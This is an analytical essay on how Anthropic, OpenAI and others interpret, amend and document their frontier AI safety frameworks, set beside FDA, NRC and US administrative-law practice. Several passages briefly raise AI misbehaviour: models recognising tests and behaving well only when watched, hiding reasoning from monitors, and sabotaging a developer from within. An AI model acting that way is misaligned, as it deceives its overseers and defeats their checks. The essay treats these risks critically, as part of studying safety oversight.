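Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but had warned that later ones might. The protections included more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy these very large files and might trigger an alarm.

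Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution that its policy allowed. The policy probably required it, since a company that has not determined whether a model needs the safeguards cannot have shown that it doesn't. Either way, the rule worked well in this case, because Anthropic added protection when it was in doubt and did not have to settle a scientific question before the release date.

Nine months later, the company still had no answer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, acknowledged this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his personal view. A company can tolerate that uncertainty as long as the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but it expected the safeguards for more capable models to be much harder to provide.

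### Claude Opus 4.6: a ruling that relied on 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If the model had, Anthropic would have had to make the case that it had brought the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own down to an acceptable level.

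Anthropic had prepared benchmark tasks to identify models that were clearly below the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cut-off scores, so the tasks could not show that it was clearly below. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company relied mainly on impressions of how Opus 4.6 handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Specialist teams wrote a report, and another internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic conceded that such assessments were more subjective than it would like.

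The system card reports that none of the 16 survey respondents believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with near-future improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the result was less clear-cut. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards.

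The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then put the chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic said that respondents had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The fifth person never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

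Asking people what they meant is reasonable when a question is hard, but Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could move the result in only one direction. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the threshold, nobody would have found out. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it noted that staff could tell from the survey's title and introduction what their answers were for. In one table, Anthropic asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, and that wording may have nudged people towards a low estimate.

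The answer options were a bigger problem, because an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. If all 16 had put it at 45 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

The policy then in force had conflicting standards for whether this evidence was enough. Its general standard was whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, and a 45 per cent chance technically counts as unlikely. But it also called for tests that gave "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", which a survey with these options could not provide.

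Anthropic also had to interpret the threshold itself. It took "fully automate" to require reliable work over long periods, not just the ability to do most of a junior researcher's short tasks, which is the natural reading of "fully". METR objected that full automation may be the wrong thing to look for. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without AI crossing the threshold. METR accepted that the risk was very low largely because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field.

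Although Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, it accepted the main duty attached to that threshold, which was to report on sabotage risk. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later, more capable frontier model, and to hold these reports to the standard that AI R&D-4 would have required. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the model's release. In it, Anthropic argued that the model did not have "dangerous coherent goals" and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence.

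Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, so it no longer mattered under the policy whether a model from Anthropic's newer Mythos and Fable lines could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic's later rulings therefore concern a higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, for example, it found that its newest model had not met this threshold.

### Clarifying, correcting and weakening

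An amendment clarifies a policy if it settles which of several readings the drafters meant. It corrects the policy if it changes the meaning because the old text did not achieve its purpose, and weakens the policy if it requires less of the company than before. An amendment can do more than one of these, and a company has a reason to prefer calling it a clarification. It helps to check whether the company would have to treat any model differently under the new text.

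| Version | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added thresholds, but dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Made the most demanding safeguards industry recommendations and introduced Risk Reports | Weaker on safeguards, stronger on disclosure |
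| 3.1, April 2026 | Chose between two readings of "doubling" AI progress | Mostly a clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold, changed who sees full Risk Reports and required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

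### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and changed who the company had to protect its weights against. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. An insider counted as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

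Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than by theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, the danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

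Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic had not defined "systems that process model weights", so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that doesn't defend against its own insiders may not be well defended against outsiders either. He also thought model theft mattered more for automated research than Anthropic did, since a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

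Greenblatt also objected to the timing. The late change made him suspect that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been breaking its policy before it changed the text. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures, which the policy allowed, but found them too burdensome to keep.

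One reply to Greenblatt was that a company learns more about a risk as a decision approaches, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen, but he thought much of the value of a published policy was that outsiders could criticise it and press for improvements before it applied. A company that weakens its policy just as it begins to bind takes that chance away, so he wanted people to treat such changes as bad unless the company explained them well.

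Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it should stop even technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others assumed a lower standard. So the footnote did settle a real disagreement. But he also thought the higher standard would have been unrealistic in the time available, which makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible but doesn't prove it. Either way, the footnote weakened the standard, because it left out some insiders whom the old text covered.

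### Version 3.0 and the case for flexibility

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected that before training or releasing its most dangerous models, it would need security that could stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists that security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment.

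Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", governments had moved slowly, and a single company could not meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

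Karnofsky gave another reason, which is directly relevant to the Opus 4.6 ruling. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have had to stop or slow its work, which would have greatly harmed the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

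This is a strong argument, since a company will more readily admit that a model is dangerous if the admission doesn't shut down its business. But the public then gets less protection along with the more honest warning. GovAI disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It still worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

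Karnofsky argued more broadly for flexibility because a badly chosen commitment can divert safety work. ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, and he worried that this had displaced ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many more threats. He also feared that staff who found a rule unreasonable would follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was less firm than many people thought. GovAI traces an exit clause back to 2023, when it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 mostly reversed this approach, and Anthropic now promises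 to delay development to strengthen safeguards only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models or when its competitors have strong safeguards.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He opposed waiting until the old rules were about to constrain Anthropic, partly because other developers would learn from a last-minute change that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Greenblatt had made much the same complaint about version 2.2.

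### Smaller changes to the thresholds

Version 3.1 came 37 days after version 3.0, in response to readers who had noticed that "doubling" could mean two things. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic wrote that the change did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's own changelog, it described the same revision as involving "some substantive changes" to bring the threshold closer to what it had intended.

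The current policy makes an important change to version 2.2's baseline for the rate of progress. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after training were worth another 3-fold. These multiply to about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase. The current policy replaces that fixed historical period with Anthropic's own figures for progress without much help from AI. Its 81-fold figure is only an example.

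The new method is sensible if the old average was a poor guide to recent progress. But under the old method, an outsider could at least compare an estimate with 1,000, whereas now the company supplies both the measurement and the baseline. The policy does not state that baseline, so it is unclear whether the threshold has become easier or harder to reach.

Version 3.3 broadened the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in one respect and narrowed it in another. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams obtain weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Now the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their consequences. But the model must also be able to replace, throughout the whole process, one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.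 A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing the specialist might have met the old definition but would not meet the new one.

Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". That makes the change a correction, and perhaps a good one if scarce expertise is the main obstacle. The company did not publish examples of models or capabilities that would be classified differently under the two definitions. Such examples would have made the effect of the change easier to judge.

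In version 3.4 Anthropic also explained why it did not count AI that only keeps progress from slowing down. Such a trend might just continue, whereas the company wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway acceleration. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The same version guarantees access to the full Risk Report for at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had it. Other staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic was growing and wanted to protect its most sensitive information, but fewer employees can now check a ruling against all the evidence. Version 3.4 was still the latest in early December 2026.

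### Notice, comment and delay

Public agencies also have to revise rules that turn out to be unclear or mistaken. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for federal agencies. An agency publishes a proposal, invites written public comments, considers them, then issues the final rule and explains its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Someone harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down, for instance because the agency ignored a serious objection.

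The law lets an agency skip the comments if it is only interpreting an existing rule, so agencies also have reasons to call a change a clarification, although a court can reject the label. The 30-day delay does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction, because the people under the rule need no time to prepare for more freedom. A loosening like the insider footnote could therefore have taken effect at once, but only after a public proposal and comments. That reasoning applies when an agency loosens a rule for somebody else. Anthropic was loosening a rule for itself, and the people with a reason to want more time were outsiders who relied on the protection.

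If Anthropic had published the insider footnote on 14 May 2025 and waited 30 days, the change would have taken effect on 13 June. The company would then have had to release Opus 4 under the old standard, use temporary measures or postpone the release.

Anthropic's process has some of the safeguards of the American procedure. Amendments need the board's approval, so the executives who propose a change cannot adopt it alone. The company usually explains its reasons and keeps old versions online. It also publishes redlines, copies with the changes marked, for some amendments. In May 2026 it listed them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline might not have helped much, but readers had to find for themselves which promises Anthropic had removed.

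Summaries are a poor substitute for the full text because the company chooses what to put in them. On the updates page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as making "minor updates" and did not mention that it had dropped its promise to define tests for the next level in advance. It did record this change in the changelog, explaining that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

The policy gives outsiders no right to see a draft, comment on it or receive a reply. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but the current policy allows it to publish them on the same day. No changelog entry mentions this change.

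Karnofsky received private comments on previews of version 3.0, and Anthropic fixed the ambiguity about "doubling" after readers found it. But Anthropic chose who saw the previews, and everyone else could comment only once the policy was in force. A public draft might have exposed the ambiguity before the company adopted the policy.

A waiting period for every amendment would be a mistake because it would also delay improvements such as the Trust's new power to request reviews. Anthropic could let stricter text take effect immediately, delay looser text by 30 days, and apply the old wording to any model already in testing. The drafters would have to declare which changes were looser. Version 3.3 broadened one part of a threshold and narrowed another, so it would be safest to treat the whole amendment as looser and wait.

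## How interpretive judgments are recorded

Outsiders can check a company's decision about what its framework means only if somebody wrote that decision down. Unlike an amendment, an interpretation doesn't change the text, so outsiders have no old and new versions to compare.

A useful record of an interpretive decision includes the question, the text applied, the evidence, the readings the company rejected, who decided, any dissent, the reason and the date. Without the rejected readings, a later reader can't tell whether anyone noticed that the wording was open. The date matters because a reason is more convincing if the company committed to it before critics asked for one. The record can be short. Half a page would be enough to explain how OpenAI reads "many" in its threshold for cyberattacks.

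Most risk management standards include recording and reporting, but Ziosi and colleagues left both out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable. American courts have worked on the subject since the 1940s.

### Reasons given at the time

Managers of a utility company bought shares in it while it was being reorganised. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, because it believed earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not require this. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds for the order, but the Court considered only the grounds the commission had relied on when it made the decision.

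The commission then reached the same result for different reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. So the rule does not guarantee a better decision, but it does stop officials from deciding first and leaving their lawyers to find a justification.

The Court set a standard for an agency's reasons in the 1983 *State Farm* case. The federal highway safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement after concluding that most manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court ruled against the agency, partly because it had never explained why it did not require airbags instead. An agency has to connect the facts it found to its choice, and it cannot ignore an obvious alternative.

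Neither ruling applies to a private company's reading of its own policy, but both show what is missing when a company explains its reading late. For example, OpenAI's spokesperson cited findings by the company's experts on GPT-5.3-Codex after a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. A court reviewing an agency's decision would look for such findings in the record from the time of the decision.

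### Elevidys: a published disagreement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left a much fuller record when its officials disagreed about Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Duchenne is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In the main trial, treated boys improved by 0.65 points more than untreated boys on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The treated boys did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they could get up from the floor. But a trial with several secondary measures will often produce a good result or two by chance, so statisticians are wary of such results once the main measure has failed.

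The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, a standard about as imprecise as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". The FDA's review teams concluded that the manufacturer had not met it, and two senior officials agreed. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them and approved the drug for a much wider group of patients, giving more weight to the secondary measures. The FDA published both his signed memo and the reviewers' objections.

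All eight items are in that file, but they don't show who was right. In 2025 two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and the FDA later restricted the drug to patients who can walk. The reviewers had mainly objected that the evidence of benefit was weak, so the deaths don't simply vindicate them. But anyone assessing Marks's decision can start from what he and his colleagues wrote in 2024 instead of relying on their memories.

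A 2007 law requires the FDA's published files on new drugs to describe disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. The files must also name the officials who took part in the approval and consent to being named. No leading AI company appears to have published anything comparable about a disputed threshold.

### A system card against the test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers the evidence well. It includes the definition of High capability in cybersecurity and explains why passing all three of the company's hacking tests is necessary but not sufficient to meet it. Hacking competitions, for instance, test only attack paths scripted in advance, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder.

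OpenAI also disclosed that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a web application test because of technical problems. It reported that the model scored 90 per cent on those, slightly above the 87 per cent scored by its predecessor, which OpenAI had kept below High because it was not consistent enough.

The card is less specific about who decided. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership had reviewed the results of earlier models and found them below High. In the same passage, it attributed the judgment on the new model only to "we".

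OpenAI's note on long-range autonomy, in the same document, covers rejected readings better than most published judgments do, because it includes both interpretations and a reason for choosing one. It omits who made the decision, when they made it and whether anyone dissented.

### Reports to the Safety Advisory Group

A fuller record probably exists inside OpenAI. Under the first version of its framework, in the copy kept by AGORA, the Preparedness team sent the Safety Advisory Group regular reports that summarised the latest evidence and recommended changes. The 2025 framework replaced these with reports on particular models' capabilities and safeguards. A safeguards report must link each way a model could cause severe harm to the protections against it, and state the limitations of the information. OpenAI promises to document the reports and the advisory group's decisions and reasoning.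 Employees can ask for a summary.

OpenAI promises the public less. For major releases, it says it will publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning for deployment, but it may summarise or redact these. It does not promise in its framework to announce when leadership rejects the group's advice. If the group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI could explain the decision in full in the system card without mentioning the advice.

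### What Anthropic must put in a Risk Report

Anthropic's policy is more specific about what a Risk Report must contain. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if other developers' models are just as dangerous.

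The report must also describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed from what it had previously reported. Anthropic must review decisions to use a powerful model internally between reports, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given new information.

This duty had an effect in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Mowshowitz had at first doubted the value of Risk Reports, but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose. His judgment assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst ones.

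Anthropic must look back at its safeguards, internal use and missed goals, but it doesn't have to revisit its earlier interpretations of the thresholds. It could interpret "significantly help" more narrowly in one report than in the last without having to mention the change. It also doesn't have to publish the date on which its executives decided. The policy requires only a coverage date, which determines which models the report describes and can be no more than 30 days before publication.

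The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists four ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide, Anthropic set out its arguments on automated research and weapons less formally.

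In the misalignment section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. A model may catch errors that tired employees miss, but Claude's trustworthiness is part of what the section has to establish. There is no corresponding heading for staff objections, although some may have shaped the argument. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish staff comments.

| Item | FDA file on Elevidys | OpenAI's note on autonomy | What Anthropic must publish in a Risk Report |
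|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text applied | Yes | Yes | The threshold, but not how the company read it |
| Evidence | Yes | Yes, elsewhere in the system card | Yes, with redactions |
| Rejected readings | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Decider | Named | Not identified | Known from the policy |
| Dissent | Published | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date of decision | Yes | No | Not required |

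### Redactions

Under the policy, Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons. Its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) used a stricter test for commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted them where publication would reveal more than the public benefit justified, and it asked an internal stress-testing team and METR to comment on its redaction choices. It also reported that it finished the main draft on 20 August 2025 and edited the text afterwards in response to reviews.

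In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic redacted an appendix and its title, so readers knew something was missing but not what it was about. The company must now disclose every redaction and try to justify each one briefly.

Readers who see a fuller version of a report may be able to check more of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages missing from the public text of the February report. They also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The 200 or more employees who must receive the complete report can also compare it with the public version, and Anthropic expects them to speak up if the public version omits too much. But they can't learn from the complete report how the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weighed it.

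### Safety cases

A safety case is a more disciplined way to record a reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

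Suppose the objective is that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The company argues that its classifiers block dangerous requests, and offers as evidence that hired attackers failed to get past them. If the scope covers only the public product, readers know that the argument does not cover conversations with contractors. A carefully written scope could expose problems like Anthropic's 11-month gap.

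The structure also helps readers see whether several protections are separate. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the combined chance is 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). That chance could be close to 10 per cent if all three safeguards depend on the same mistaken assumption. The possibility that models recognise tests threatens Anthropic's argument in this way, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could weaken several claims at once.

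OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into established practice.

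OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines would fill several gaps in its records. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that a colleague must look for weaknesses in the case, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent report. The training team has to answer the report. People in named positions, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all affected training.

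The company must also store logs of its models' actions in training, testing and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines do not mention the same protection for the safety case or the dissent report. The omission matters because people have more reason to revise an embarrassing memo than a log of commands. Because the guidelines concern training, they also do not oblige OpenAI to write a dissent report when it interprets a release threshold.

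Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover predicts that companies will therefore fill the gaps in their safety cases with unprincipled judgments and, under pressure to continue, end up approving what they were going to do anyway.

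This worry has a precedent outside AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had treated the work as paperwork, and had missed the danger largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service must be safe.

Westover objects to using safety cases to decide whether development may continue. The objection is weaker against using them as records, since a bad argument is easier to attack once it is written down. The Nimrod reviewers could show where the reasoning had gone wrong because they had the document. But the document did not help the crew, and a company that treats a completed safety case as proof of safety may be worse off than one that admits it is guessing.

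### What the EU's code adds

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model the code covers. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders' views informed the decision. The companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and be able to produce this information for at least ten years.

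The code also requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This requirement is not among the eight items, but it would improve any record. For instance, if a company accepts a risk because its monitors can read a model's reasoning, it should write down that the justification fails once a model can hide that reasoning. Someone reviewing the next model would then know to check for that ability.

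OpenAI's governance framework adopts this requirement and commits the company to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, as could happen after a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but skips the update if, among other things, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves work, but the older model's report may stay out of date while people are still using the model.

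The code requires a better record than most of what companies publish, but the record is mainly for regulators, and the public may see only a summary. The code doesn't require the company to name individual decision-makers or report dissent.

### Precedent

No leading AI company appears to publish its past interpretations as decisions that bind later ones. Courts, by contrast, write down their reasons partly so that later courts can follow them. Anthropic keeps an archive of old policies with many of the changes marked, but the archive doesn't record how staff interpreted the wording. OpenAI reused its February interpretation of the autonomy condition when it assessed Astra, but it had not promised to and could have adopted a different one without explaining why.

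Precedents can form without anyone publishing them. The historian and sociologist Laura Stark observed the meetings of American research ethics boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). These boards apply broad federal rules to particular experiments, and Stark found that members relied on their own board's earlier decisions, which she called local precedents. This made each board's decisions fairly consistent, but boards with different histories could reach different conclusions about the same kind of study.

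AI companies also have general rules, specialised staff and meetings closed to outsiders. Evaluators at one company may have decided years ago what counts as a "hardened" target, while those at another chose a different definition. If so, two models with the same label may differ considerably in what they can do. Local precedents also depend on people remembering them. When OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work in July 2026, it could have lost interpretations that the staff who moved on had never written down.

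A strict duty to follow precedent would be a mistake in a field this young because it would preserve early errors. OpenAI accepted weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, and that standard of proof should not bind judgments about stronger models. American agencies follow a more flexible rule. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons. A company could adopt the same rule by numbering its interpretations and stating what has changed each time it departs from one.

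### The costs of writing it down

Some secrecy is justified. An attacker might learn from a detailed account of why a model fell short of a weapons threshold which steps the model can help with, and a list of security weaknesses is useful to thieves. But the dangerous details are mostly in the evidence, so a company could usually publish the question, the framework text at issue, the rejected readings, who decided and the date without helping anyone build a weapon.

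Legal exposure is a harder problem. If an evaluator writes a memo saying that the safeguards are inadequate and the model later contributes to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use the memo to help prove that the company knew of the danger. The FDA faces much less of this risk, because patients generally cannot sue it for approving a drug. An AI company that copied the Elevidys file would take on more legal risk than the FDA does, so companies understandably prefer to write "we determined".

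A company may respond to disclosure requirements by routing its discussions through lawyers, whose advice it can often keep confidential. Staff may also bury a clear objection among minor caveats or raise it only in conversation, much as Reiss feared would happen with openness in courts. A rule requiring immediate publication of every memo would probably make the memos less candid.

The FDA's rule that officials are named only with their consent is a partial answer. An AI company could publish the substance of a dissent without naming the dissenter, but name the executive who overruled it. It could also delay publication until the model is no longer on sale, although the record would then be more useful to historians than to users.

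For records that have to stay secret, the company could publish a cryptographic hash on the day of the decision. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. Years later, an auditor or a court with access to the file could confirm that nobody had changed it. This would cost almost nothing and would address the problem in *Chenery* by preventing the company from replacing its original reasons with better ones. The company could still record reasons other than its real ones at the time of the decision, and only people who were present would know.

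## Dissent, review and audit inside the company

A written record helps only if someone can use it to challenge the decision. Employees are often the first people able to do this, because they know the evidence and can object before a release. Their influence depends on whether the person who hears the objection is independent of the decision-maker, can see the evidence, and can require an answer.

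### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who suspects the company has broken its framework can report this anonymously or by name. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any problem it confirms. It also promises to protect the employee from retaliation.

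The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. This rule is valuable because it prevents the officer from keeping a report from the board by dismissing it. But the board may not hear of a dismissed report for up to three months, and the model may be on sale by then. The board hears promptly only if the company confirms the report and finds a material safety risk.

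If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, the framework requires at least one recipient to be a board member. Under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, such reports went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company with the officer and is the chief executive's sister, so a board member is probably a better choice. The framework has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

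The process works better for clear breaches than for disagreements about what the policy means. If an evaluator thinks the officer has interpreted "significantly help" too narrowly, the company can reply that the officer has the power to interpret the policy and that it followed the officer's interpretation. The evaluator could argue that the complaint is about the officer's conduct and should go to a director, but it is unclear whether an honest misreading counts as conduct.

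In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations, which may help with such cases. It published the revised policy in March. An employee can now ask about an unclear phrase without accusing a colleague. The company's announcement does not specify who answers these inquiries or whether anyone keeps the answers. If the officer's own staff answer them, those staff may spread the officer's reading without testing it. A list of the questions, with names removed, would at least show the board which words employees find unclear.

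Staff can also comment on a draft Risk Report to object without alleging a breach, but the directors normally see those comments only after the executives have decided.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Earlier that year it had faced criticism over exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and it dropped those terms. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI invites employees to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation". That wording covers disagreements about what the framework means more clearly than Anthropic's does. But the framework does not commit OpenAI to giving the board regular updates on these concerns, and it has no separate route for complaints about the chief executive.

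Google DeepMind is harder to assess. In December 2025 AIWI listed it with xAI, Meta and Mistral as having published their internal whistleblowing policies only in fragments or not at all. AIWI compared only how open the companies were, so DeepMind's staff may have good channels that outsiders can't see. None of the six companies in the comparison published regular figures on the number and outcomes of the reports they received.

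OpenAI's training guidelines assign a colleague to write a dissent report. An assigned critic is less likely to seem disloyal, since criticism is the job, but may also be less persuasive. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups produced more original ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. A company also needs a way for unassigned critics to object.

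### Formal dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has given its staff formal ways to disagree since 1980. The procedures are a useful comparison because the disputes are technical and are often about how much risk is acceptable.

The NRC's non-concurrence process applies while a document is still a draft. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an inspection report that ten inspectors and supervisors had to approve. If one of them had refused, the signature page would have recorded the refusal beside the others' approvals. An employee who objects explains why on a form, and their supervisor adds a view. The NRC then adds its evaluation of the concerns and its final position. The form can go with the draft to the manager who signs it. The employee may still refuse to agree at the end, and can ask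 the agency to make the form public.

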